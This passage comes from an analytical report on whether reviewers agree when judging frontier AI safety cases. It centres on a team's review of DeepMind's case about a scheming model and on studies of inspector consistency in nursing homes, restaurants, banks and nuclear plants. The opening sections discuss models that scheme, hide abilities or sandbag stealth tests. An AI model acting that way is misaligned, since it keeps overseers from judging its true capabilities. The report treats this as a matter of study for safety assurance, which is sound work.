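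A defender of DeepMind could answer both examples. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded that threshold, but it was an honest mistake, and DeepMind's text is about a model that schemes. The outage is a good counterexample if the reviewers are assessing the broad claim in the diagram. Under the narrow claim in the text, it shows only that ordinary controls can fail, which weakens DeepMind's premise without refuting the claim. The reviewers' decision about scope therefore affects how much a defeater counts several steps later.

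Reviewers have no rule for when to stop looking. Barrett and colleagues brainstormed arguments against DeepMind's safety case and developed the three most promising. These were that DeepMind relied too much on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than the company. Another team could have chosen different arguments. When Barrett and colleagues reread their first notes at the end of the project, they found a few significant points they had never followed up, such as DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between.

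The first notes also give a hint of how much individual reviewers differ. Each team member read the case alone and wrote down any doubts before discussing them. Together, the notes already contained many of the concerns that the team spent the next six weeks working out in detail. But how much each member spotted on first reading clearly correlated with their experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance. Barrett and colleagues give no figure for how far the six lists overlapped, which would have been a direct measure of consistency. If a regulator had assigned the case to just one of the six, DeepMind would have had to answer different objections depending on the reviewer.

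### Weighing the evidence

The reviewers weighed a test result by asking how much more likely that result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, a model without stealth will probably fail a stealth test. But if a stealthy model would probably fail too, because the test is badly designed or the model is sandbagging, the failure is almost no evidence that the model lacks stealth.

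They asked this about DeepMind's two sets of tests, and considered whether the tests represented the ability in question, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to actual use. For both sets, they found "moderate confirmation" that the model does not reliably show the behaviours the tests measure, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks the underlying abilities in deployment, which is the claim DeepMind needed.

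Much of the shortfall came from overlap between tests. In nine of DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tests, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. They graded two of the remaining stealth tests inconsistently, treating them as barely informative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

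Barrett and colleagues used a scale of five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers. They explain that the probabilities required were highly subjective, that the pieces of evidence overlapped, and that the main disagreements were about what the tests measured. The two team members who weighed the evidence found that doing so helped them think about it from different angles, but they did not find the resulting grades directly useful.

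### How two careful reviewers reach opposite verdicts

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this step. Suppose two reviewers are assessing the claim that a model lacks a certain dangerous ability, and the model has done badly on tests of that ability. The claim passes if it is at least 99 percent probable, or odds of 99 to 1. Before seeing the test results, both reviewers consider it 90 percent probable, or 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each reviewer multiplies these starting odds by the probability of the results if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false.

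Both reviewers think that a model without the ability would do this badly on the tests 80 percent of the time, but they disagree about how often a model with the ability would. The first reviewer trusts the tests and says 4 percent. The second worries that the tests are narrow and that a capable model might hold back, and says 16 percent.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the tests | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
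| Chance of these results if the model lacks the ability | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of these results if the model has the ability | 4% | 16% |
| Factor by which the odds grow | 20 | 5 |
| Odds after the tests | 180 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Verdict at a pass mark of 99% | Pass | Fail |

Neither reviewer has made a mistake. They agree on the test scores, the starting odds and the pass mark, and both think the claim is very probably true. They differ over one number, which neither can look up because it describes how a model with the ability would behave on these particular tests.

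The claim passes with any factor of 11 or more, so two reviewers who put it at 15 and 50 would both pass the case even though their estimates differ by more than a factor of three. With a pass mark of 95 percent, both reviewers in the table would pass the case, and at 99.9 percent both would fail it. Disagreement changes the verdict only when the pass mark falls between the reviewers' estimates, much as the method of counting training compute matters only for models close to the threshold. Different starting odds can also change the verdict. If the first reviewer had started at 4 to 1, her factor of 20 would have given odds of only 80 to 1, or 98.8 percent, and she would have failed the case too.

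Overlapping tests can have an even larger effect. Suppose that each of eleven tests alone multiplies the odds by 1.5. A reviewer who treats all eleven as independent multiplies the odds by about 86 and ends up at 99.9 percent. Another reviewer might think the tests amount to only about three independent ones, as Barrett and colleagues thought of DeepMind's situational-awareness tests. That reviewer multiplies the odds by about 3.4 and ends up at 96.8 percent.

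Verbal grades avoid false precision, but they can hide disagreement. Both reviewers in the table might call the evidence "moderate" and discover only at the verdict that one meant a factor of 5 and the other a factor of 20.

Researchers have proposed formulas that combine many such judgements into a single figure for a whole case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these techniques for NASA and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. They could not test the other three in the same way, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable. A common problem was that a formula could mask missing evidence. With a plain average, a case that deals perfectly with 20 hazards and ignores a 21st would score 95 percent, even if the 21st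 could kill people. If a regulator required such a formula, the arithmetic would be consistent, but reviewers would still choose the numbers that go into it.

Practitioners seem to share these reservations. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases (a broader term that also covers arguments about security and reliability). They most often gained confidence in a case through peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods, had concerns about numerical ones, and named subjectivity as one of the barriers to assessing confidence.

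### Judging the remaining doubt and deciding

Some doubt remains after every review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain that in safety-critical industries, a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. UK regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works well enough when people can estimate both the effort and the improvement. But Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm seems infinite, so hardly any effort would count as disproportionate.

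Engineers also disagree over how much credit a developer deserves for resolving a doubt. According to Diemert and colleagues, some hold that answering a defeater only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised it. Others hold that the argument becomes stronger because it has survived a challenge. Suppose one developer lists 40 defeaters and resolves 38, while another lists two and resolves both. On the first view, the developer with two defeaters is ahead, since it has no unresolved doubts. On the second view, the developer with 40 may well have the better case, and the other's short list may just mean that it did not look very hard.

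DeepMind listed its own defeaters but neither estimated the risk they posed nor explained why it was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody could accept the remaining risk on that basis. They had no power to approve or block anything, so they did not have to choose, as a regulator would, between accepting the case, rejecting it and sending it back. They say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information before continuing. A regulator's reviewers would have the same option. One might return an incomplete case in the first week, while another might spend months filling in the gaps in the same case, as this team did.

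The team found that the case had significant gaps for a decision this important, and attributed them more to the current state of the field than to DeepMind. This finding is credible where readers can check it against DeepMind's paper, as with the missing definition of severe harm. It is less certain where DeepMind may have relevant material that it did not publish. DeepMind's only contact with the team was to provide some clarification of the top-level claim beforehand and to have a chance to comment on a draft. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked more closely with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. If DeepMind intended the case as research, the reviewers also held it to a standard it was not meant to meet.

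The team also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a recognised way to counteract a developer's bias towards its own conclusions, but reviewers who started out neutral might have graded the same evidence more generously. Some members had never worked on safety cases before. Barrett and colleagues credit Assurance 2.0 with helping to identify the important concerns, but one of them, Bloomfield, is a creator of the method, and no second team reviewed the case without it for comparison. The exercise shows that outsiders can find substantial problems in a safety case in three months of part-time work, but not whether another six people would have found the same ones.

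### What counts as a good safety case

Reviewers may also disagree because they learned different ideas of what a safety case is for. Feakins and colleagues distinguish an assurance school, which grew up in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from an alignment school, which has developed safety cases for frontier AI since about 2024. They belong to the assurance school and criticise the alignment school.

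Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when developers write the safety case. In the assurance school, engineers start the case when they start designing the system and update it until they retire the system, whereas developers in the alignment school mostly write it once the model exists, to justify deploying it. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development. An aircraft's not having crashed in tests is only part of the evidence that it is safe. They would want a frontier model's safety case to cover, for example, what the developer left out of the training data and how it weighed the risks of a new design before building it.

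Reviewers from the two schools would judge DeepMind's case differently. A reviewer from the alignment school would ask mainly whether the tests show that the finished model lacks the dangerous abilities. She might find the tests too narrow and ask for better ones. A reviewer from the assurance school would ask for the hazard log, a running record of what could go wrong and what the developer did about it, and for evidence about the company's management and safety culture. DeepMind published none of this, so he could fail the case before looking at any test scores. In one of their three counter-arguments, Barrett and colleagues similarly argued that no amount of testing the model can make up for missing evidence about the organisation behind it.

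The schools disagree about organisational evidence even in principle. Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues, of the alignment school, as implying that arguments from a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety may depend on the people around it.

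They also ask who decides which hazards a case must cover. Papers from the alignment school concentrate on catastrophes. But a model that flatters its users could cause widespread psychological harm without causing a catastrophe, and a reviewer used to a wider notion of harm might call a case incomplete for leaving this out.

Feakins and colleagues argue that the alignment school has to take these criticisms seriously because its writers recommend safety cases on the grounds that they have been useful in safety-critical industries. If the frontier AI version drops the techniques that made safety cases useful there, that track record no longer supports the recommendation. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on the track record alone. It does not show that every technique has to be kept, and Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier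 AI. A case about a finished model could in principle be convincing on its own merits if the tests were good enough. The argument for looking at the whole development process is strongest where tests are weak, which for now includes most claims that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

Clymer and colleagues proposed turning successful safety arguments into hard standards, which would give reviewers something firmer to check against. Feakins and colleagues reject this because they see a safety case as a document that changes with the system and its context, and think fixed standards would remove the flexibility that justifies using one. A regulator that wants reviewers to agree more, for example by publishing guidance, will have to choose between these views or say which parts of each it accepts.

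The two schools overlap, however. Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and colleagues for recommending "risk cases", which are arguments that a system is dangerous, because the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Yet Barrett and colleagues, who also work in the assurance tradition, wrote counter-cases that serve a similar purpose, though they argued only that DeepMind had not proved its conclusion.

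### How far reviewers agree

Having many reviewers assess the same safety case separately, then comparing their verdicts, would show directly how much all this matters. A search found few such studies, and none that used both professional reviewers and a complete case.

In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) gave short arguments to 31 master's students in information technology and told them how well supported the premises were. The students rated how acceptable each conclusion was, on a four-step scale from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and how confident they were about it, on a six-step scale. Each student made 50 assessments and later repeated 10 of them. Depending on the type of argument, the second answer typically differed from the first by 0.62 to 0.87 of a step for acceptability and by 0.84 to 1.03 steps for confidence.

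These figures compare students with themselves. Two different people should on average differ by at least as much, since each is just as inconsistent and they may also hold different views. The true figures may be worse, because Cyra and Górski analysed only 24 of the questionnaires and left out some students whose answers seemed unreasonable. Graydon and Holloway add that students may not assess arguments the way experienced professionals do, and that five short arguments of each type may not represent arguments in general. Real reviewers also have more time and can discuss a case with colleagues. But the students' task was much easier than a real review, since they did not have to judge the premises, find defeaters or decide what the case was about.

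*Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) describes a case study in which two companies with opposing interests, the developer of a computer service and its operator, reviewed each other's parts of an assurance case. The operator kept asking for more evidence, sometimes almost more than the developer could produce, and the service's owner often had to settle the matter. The developer's part went through ten revisions and the operator's through two, a difference the study attributes to the reviewers' expertise. The service's users, who also had a chance to comment, found no weaknesses.

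*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) measured agreement on a related task. Two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores to 18 and differed by more than one point on only one. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises large differences. This is reasonably good, though a one-point difference is enough to reverse a verdict if the pass mark lies between the two scores. The assessors disagreed mostly where a developer had described a control in writing but provided nothing they could inspect. A safety case consists largely of written explanation, so its reviewers may well agree less often.

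Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated the same AI responses for use in mental health. Only about 27 percent of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. They disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. They also disagreed systematically, because they worked from different clinical frameworks and each applied their own fairly consistently. Averaging all three experts' scores did not raise agreement to a good level on any of the qualities they rated. If safety-case reviewers also work from different frameworks, a regulator cannot count on extra reviewers to cancel out their differences, because the average will depend on how many reviewers use each framework.

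## What studies of inspectors show about consistency

Researchers know somewhat more about agreement among inspectors than among reviewers of safety cases, but still not much. When Braithwaite and Braithwaite wrote about nursing homes in 1995, they knew of almost no such studies in any other field. They explained that such studies were rare because agencies fear giving defence lawyers proof that verdicts are arbitrary, and because inspecting the same place twice is expensive and disruptive. Useful evidence has since come from inspections of restaurants, banks and nuclear reactors.

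### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two assessors reach the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly everyone passes. Suppose two inspectors separately visit the same 100 sites, each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 84. If they had given out those verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because both would pass a site 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail it 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

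Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (84 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.11. If each inspector passed half the sites, chance agreement would be only 50 percent, and the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

| | Each passes 90 of 100 sites | Each passes 50 of 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail | 2 | 42 |
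| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

When each inspector passes 90 sites and fails ten, they both fail only two of the same sites. A site that one inspector fails would have an 80 percent chance of passing with the other. When each passes half the sites, that chance is 16 percent.

When inspectors give scores instead of verdicts, their consistency can be measured with a reliability coefficient, which is close to 1 when two inspectors' scores rise and fall together. Some versions, including the ordinary correlation, ignore constant differences in strictness. If an inspector always gives three points less than her colleague, their scores correlate perfectly, even though she would fail sites that he narrowly passes.

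Other researchers measure overlap, which is the number of violations both teams cited divided by the number cited by at least one team. Suppose two teams check the same 500 rules, and each cites 20 violations, five of which are the same. Together they cite 35 different violations, so the overlap is 14 percent. But they also agree that the site complied with 465 rules, so they agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94 percent. Kappa is 0.22. Because the same two inspections can produce such different figures, it is risky to compare studies that use different measures.

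### Broad standards in Australian nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes, after negotiating them with state governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups. Among other things, homes had to provide a "homelike environment" and respect residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite thought inspectors could not apply such standards consistently. When describing the standards to American regulators, they apologised and said that Australia still had to work out the detail.

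They then tested the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors visited each home as usual, while an experienced nurse inspected it alone and was forbidden to discuss the standards with the team. The team and the nurse each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required" before comparing their ratings.

The reliability coefficient for the homes' total scores was 0.93 before the two sides discussed their differences and 0.96 afterwards. It was still 0.96 after the homes had responded to the findings. Even on the homelike environment, the two sides gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes before conferring and 94 percent afterwards.

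These figures do not come from testing homes that easily met the standards. The researchers had told the nurses to favour homes with problems for the test, and the homes tested met 18 of the 31 standards on average, compared with 23 for all homes. For a standard that about three in five homes meet, the two sides would agree by chance only a little over 50 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were as likely to have collected different information as to have interpreted the standard differently.

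The verdicts also seem to have been fairly predictable. When 410 directors of nursing rated their own homes, they agreed with the inspectors on an average of 92 percent of ratings. Nearly all directors in the country had attended a course on the standards. But the 410 rated their homes soon after an inspection, so some may already have known what the inspectors thought.

The coefficient of 0.93 overstates agreement, because differences on individual standards partly cancel out in a total. An inspector who is harsher than another about food but more lenient about privacy may still give the same total score. There was also only one nurse, although Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that this probably lowered agreement, since she admitted to missing something more often than the teams did. They did not test whether inspectors from different states would agree, and their own observations suggested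 serious problems with consistency between states.

### Hundreds of rules in American nursing homes

American regulators had done the opposite. Whenever the industry, consumer groups or lawyers complained that a standard was vague, lawmakers tended to split it into narrower ones. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal requirements, and state requirements brought the total for most inspectors to over a thousand. Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected three studies in which two teams had inspected the same homes.

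| Place | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Violations cited by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About 30 days | 8% of all those cited |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | 25% of those the first team cited |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% of all those cited |

The Tennessee figure uses a different base from the other two. The second team there cited twice as many violations as the first, so for every 100 violations the first team cited, the two teams together cited about 275 different ones, and both cited 25 of these. That is an overlap of about 9 percent, almost as low as Wisconsin's.

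Repairs between the two visits probably don't explain the low overlap, because they would have left the second team fewer violations to find, and in both Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more. An internal government memorandum on the Wisconsin inspections concluded that most of the violations the second team found were already present during the first visit. Neither Wisconsin team cited any violations at the most serious level, so they agreed perfectly there. At the next level down, the state team cited three violations and the federal team cited 28.

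Braithwaite and Braithwaite conclude that the Australian standards were more reliable "by a wide margin", but this depends heavily on which American study one uses. Where teams cite only a small share of several hundred rules, an overlap of 58 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7, and one of 8 percent to about 0.1. Agreement of 84 percent, the figure for the first Australian standard on the list, also gives a kappa of about 0.7 if three in five homes met the standard. The wide margin therefore comes from Wisconsin and Tennessee. In New York and Massachusetts, where the two teams inspected at the same time, as they did in Australia, American inspectors may have agreed about as well as Australian ones, though it is hard to be sure with only 13 homes.

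The American evidence still counts against the idea that precise rules guarantee agreement. In an earlier Wisconsin project, five pairs of professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria with a reliability of 0.78, so American professionals could evidently agree about the quality of a home. But in a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of violations government inspectors had cited, which suggests that the official count measured something other than the quality those professionals had agreed on.

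### Why more rules can lower consistency

No inspector could check a thousand rules in one visit, so different inspectors checked different ones. Braithwaite and Braithwaite, whose project observed 44 American inspections, found that inspectors forgot some rules. One inspector said that his state's teams used about 10 percent of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Inspectors also tended to find violations in their own field, such as nursing or pharmacy. One team marked all the dietary rules as met because the food problems looked too serious to investigate in the time available. A dietician who came two weeks later found violations of many of those rules.

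Inspectors usually began with an overall sense of what was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. The same problem could produce three citations or none, depending on how hard they looked. They could cite a rule the home had broken before, which made the problem a repeat violation, or one with no real consequences. Legislators had added rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the longer list gave inspectors more rules to choose from, as the legal realists would have expected.

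An Australian inspection team could discuss all 31 standards one at a time. It had to list good and bad points under each standard and explain every rating to the home's managers, so inspectors noticed when they lacked evidence and went back for it. American inspectors reported only violations and marked the remaining rules as met without discussing them.

Detailed instructions for checking each rule also caused problems. In a New York trial, inspectors were supposed to judge from a resident's chart whether a bedsore was improving. One of the two inspectors also watched staff treating the resident and saw that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators recorded this as a mistake that had caused the inspectors to disagree. The inspectors would have agreed if both had missed that the sore was getting worse.

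Inspectors also differ over whether to enforce a rule that defeats its own purpose. In Chicago, an inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms sharing a toilet, which was against the rules. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them. The inspector let it pass but warned the managers that another inspector might not. Australian inspectors only had to ask what was best for the residents. They could also ask residents whether they liked the food instead of deciding for themselves whether it was good.

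This is a plausible account of how adding rules can reduce agreement, but nobody changed the number of rules while keeping everything else the same. Australian homes were also smaller, the industry had helped to write the standards, and American inspectors worked under a greater threat of litigation. Braithwaite and Braithwaite admit that their conclusion about the two countries "may simply not be true", because all the studies were small and flawed, though they would be surprised if it were wrong.

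Australian inspectors may also have agreed partly because their checks were not thorough. To check that residents controlled their own money, they asked staff how the system worked, looked at the paperwork, and asked residents and visitors about problems. Two teams doing this would probably agree, but a team that audited the accounts might find fraud and correctly reach a different verdict. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors.

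A search found no repeat of the Australian test. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) restates the original figures. In the United States, the problem seems to have persisted. Congress ordered the government to test and validate a new inspection method by 1990, but the government never did, according to *The Broken Promise of OBRA '87* (Harkins, 2014). Harkins, a former partner in a law firm's health care department, reviews studies going back to the 1970s and argues that inspections remained inconsistent and inaccurate. He adds that researchers look mainly for violations that inspectors missed and rarely for ones they cited wrongly.

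### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

Health inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County often disagreed when they inspected the same kitchen together. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks working with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections. They scored violations separately before comparing notes, and they disagreed 60 percent of the time.

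Ho and Elias (2019) explain this figure more fully in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. In 60 percent of inspections, the two inspectors cited major items in the health code differently, even though they agreed about the risks from the food. Like American nursing-home inspectors, they could agree that something was wrong but differ over which rule it violated.

The 60 percent appears to count every inspection with a difference on at least one major item, so it may make the inspectors seem less consistent than they are. If there were 20 such items and the inspectors agreed on each about 95.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would still differ on at least one item in 60 percent of inspections. By the same calculation, Australian inspectors with 88 percent agreement on each of 31 standards would agree on all 31 in only about 2 percent of homes.

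A single difference between inspectors can matter if the agency uses the results to assign public ratings, because a restaurant near the boundary between two ratings could get the worse one. Inspectors cited critical violations, which are more directly linked to illness, more consistently than others. This suggests that they disagreed more about less dangerous violations, though those disagreements could still affect a restaurant's score.

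The trial also compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups carried out alone. Inspectors who had worked in pairs and received training on the items they disagreed about recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations and varied less from one another. Peer review seems to help, although Ho and Elias report that substantial differences remained.

The consequences of a verdict can also influence the inspector. After King County began displaying restaurant ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but independent observers found no appreciable improvement in food handling. Ho and Elias take this as a sign that the rating system made inspectors more lenient. An assessor may find it harder to record a failure that the public will see.

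In New York City, whether a restaurant passed inspection depended partly on which inspector it got. Ho cites a 2009 audit of about 160 inspectors whom the city assigned to restaurants at random. A restaurant failed at 28 violation points, but some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others an average of 50. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the inspectors who averaged 50 were sent to much dirtier restaurants.

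### Strict and lenient bank supervisors

Under American banking law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining banks with state charters, with 12 or 18 months between visits. The federal supervisor is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation as a natural experiment to compare state and federal supervisors in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014.

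Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks do not choose which supervisor comes when, so on average the same banks should be equally healthy whichever supervisor examines them. Yet federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades.

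The gap appeared in all six components but was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. This is good evidence for the usual view that judgement leads to inconsistent verdicts. A CAMELS rating is closer to a broad standard than to the "identical rules" that Agarwal and colleagues say the supervisors apply, because examiners have to decide what the evidence about a bank shows overall.

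State supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was weak, especially when unemployment was high. They were also more lenient when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that officials went easy on banks that might later hire them. Apparently an honest assessor can still be influenced by how a harsh verdict would affect the people around her.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012), the state officials' professional association, objected to an earlier version of the paper. It said that state and federal supervisors discuss examinations and ratings with each other whichever is in charge. It argued that a bank's condition changes too much between visits for a simple model to isolate the supervisor's effect. It also called supervision "as much about art as it is about science" and rejected what it saw as a presumption that the harsher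 rating must be correct.

Coordination does not explain the gap, since supervisors who consult each other should give more similar ratings. Changes over time are a weaker objection than they seem, because a fixed rotation should expose both supervisors to good and bad periods about equally. However, the rotation stops for troubled banks (Columbia SIPA discussion slides, 2026), so the comparison provides less evidence about how supervisors behave once a bank is in serious difficulty.

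The association is right that strictness is not the same as accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues do have some evidence about accuracy, because they found that banks whose state supervisors were more lenient than their federal ones were more likely to get into severe distress later. But a harsh rating can do damage too. Correia, Luck and Verner find in *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025) that stricter supervision reduces what failing banks cost the FDIC but also reduces lending. Even supervisors who made the same forecast about a bank could therefore disagree about how strict to be.

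More recent research also finds differences between individual examiners. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) report in *Weighted Noise* that getting a tougher examiner makes a bank raise its capital and cut lending for years. Examiners gave about half the weight in their ratings to management quality, which is subjective and, according to the paper, a major source of disagreement. They also weighted more objective matters such as capital differently, so two examiners could agree on every component and still give a bank different overall ratings.

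Despite this noise, the ratings predicted which banks would deteriorate better than a simple model using only hard data, evidently because examiners' judgement included information that the model missed. Replacing the examiners with such a model would have made the ratings more consistent but less accurate. More complex machine-learning models did beat the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks.

According to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), American regulators proposed in May 2026 to narrow what the management rating covers and give it less influence on the overall rating, partly to make ratings more consistent.

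### Minor and serious findings at nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects reactors through four regional offices that follow the same regulations. In *Nuclear Power* (2013), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted each office's inspection findings between 2000 and 2012. It separated minor findings, which had very low safety significance, from more serious ones.

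| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Minor findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Minor findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Share of reactors in a fleet | 62% | 94% | 71% | 24% |

Inspectors in the West recorded 2.7 times as many minor findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. Unlike the restaurant inspectors, the two groups inspected different sites, so western reactors may actually have had more problems. NRC officials suggested several reasons why they might, and GAO checked those reasons against the data.

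Longer inspections do not explain the regional difference, because western inspectors also found more than twice as much per hour. Age does not explain it either, since western reactors were younger on average. Ownership may explain part of it. A company that runs a fleet of several plants can apply lessons from one to the others, and fleets were most common in the Southeast and rarest in the West. But the Midwest had a larger share of its reactors in fleets than the Northeast and still had more minor findings, so ownership cannot explain all of it. GAO could not test whether maintenance was worse at some plants, because the data were not readily available.

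Some NRC officials, including inspectors in the West, believed that the western office pursued minor problems more aggressively. They also said that managers disagreed about when a problem was more than minor, and that inspectors could record several problems as one finding or separately. A region's total can therefore depend on how its inspectors count problems, as it did with citations in American nursing homes.

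NRC (2013) accepted in its reply to Congress that the regions differed on minor findings and promised to look for the causes, but maintained that its oversight was reliable and effective. GAO later recorded that the agency gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same exercise in identifying failings and judging their seriousness. Differences between the regions' reactors therefore could not explain differences in the answers. The exercise was close to the experiment that Diver had proposed for testing a rule's wording. The agency's analysis in December 2014 confirmed that regions applied some of its guidance differently.

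In the NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), a senior official blamed inconsistent oversight on unclear guidance and on training that regions had not shared widely enough. Inspectors' experience made no apparent difference. The inconsistency lasted longer than it might have because the agency's annual reviews of its own work concentrated on serious findings.

Serious findings were more even across three of the regions, at around two per reactor. The Midwest had almost twice as many, mainly because it recorded far more violations at the lowest of the serious levels. The NRC told GAO that headquarters helps to assess serious findings and has to approve enforcement, which would reduce regional differences. Minor findings are not always harmless, though. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer quoted by CBS News, warned that tolerating minor problems sets the stage for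 major ones.

Regional averages can also hide differences between individual inspectors. Ho cites a study of 40 nuclear inspectors whose detection rates ranged from less than 10 percent of violations to more than 60 percent. If two inspectors in the same office differ that much, the office's total can be average even though one plant gets a much closer inspection than another.

### From inspections to safety cases

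These studies weaken the claim that assessors apply rules consistently, but they do not show that rules are worse than broad standards. *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017) cites evidence that criminal sentencing rules reduced differences between judges, but also that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. American nursing-home inspectors had trouble being consistent largely because they could not check all their rules. A frontier AI regulator with a dozen precise requirements would not have this problem, though it might develop it if it added a new rule after every dispute.

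Consistency also varies when assessors rely on judgement. Australian inspectors agreed well about dignity and a homelike environment. Immigration judges in New York, who decide whether an asylum applicant has a "well-founded fear" of persecution, seem to have agreed very poorly. Ho reports that among judges with more than 100 cases, one granted asylum in 6 percent and another in 91 percent, although the office assigned cases without regard to their merits. The two standards are worded about equally vaguely, but the Australian inspectors worked in teams, talked through every standard, had to justify their ratings to the home, and could ask residents about the outcome they were judging.

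Reviewing a safety case for a frontier model differs from the work of the inspectors in these studies. A restaurant inspector looks at a kitchen as it is today, whereas the reviewer has to judge an argument about what the model could do after release. An Australian inspector could ask residents whether they liked their lunch, but the reviewer has no one to ask about a catastrophe that has not happened. Inspectors also see many similar sites and can learn from colleagues what usually counts as a violation, while the reviewer may face a new kind of argument about a new kind of system each time.

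Bank examiners are the closest comparison to AI reviewers, since they combine many kinds of evidence, including their assessment of the company's management, into an overall judgement about the future. Their experience suggests that AI reviewers could differ systematically in strictness and in the weight they give to different evidence. But enough banks deteriorate for researchers to check which examiners' ratings were right. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes for checking the judgements of safety case reviewers.

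A safety case also ends in a single decision to accept or reject it. In a home's total score, an Australian inspector's harsh rating on one standard could cancel out a lenient rating on another. But if a reviewer rejects one essential step of a safety case, the whole argument fails, however lenient she was about the rest. The figure of 0.93 for total scores is therefore a poor guide to how often two reviewers would make the same decision.

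Measuring that directly would be difficult because frontier developers produce few cases. If two reviewers agreed on 42 of 50 cases, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 71 and 93 percent. If they agreed on eight of ten, it could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent, a range that includes both near-perfect consistency and the 50 percent agreement expected from tossing coins.

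## Regulators that already review safety cases

British regulators have decades of experience with safety cases. Companies need them to run nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and the owners or managers of residential towers in England must now write them too. In all three regimes, the organisation responsible for the risk (the "dutyholder") prepares the case, and a regulator reviews it against a broad standard.

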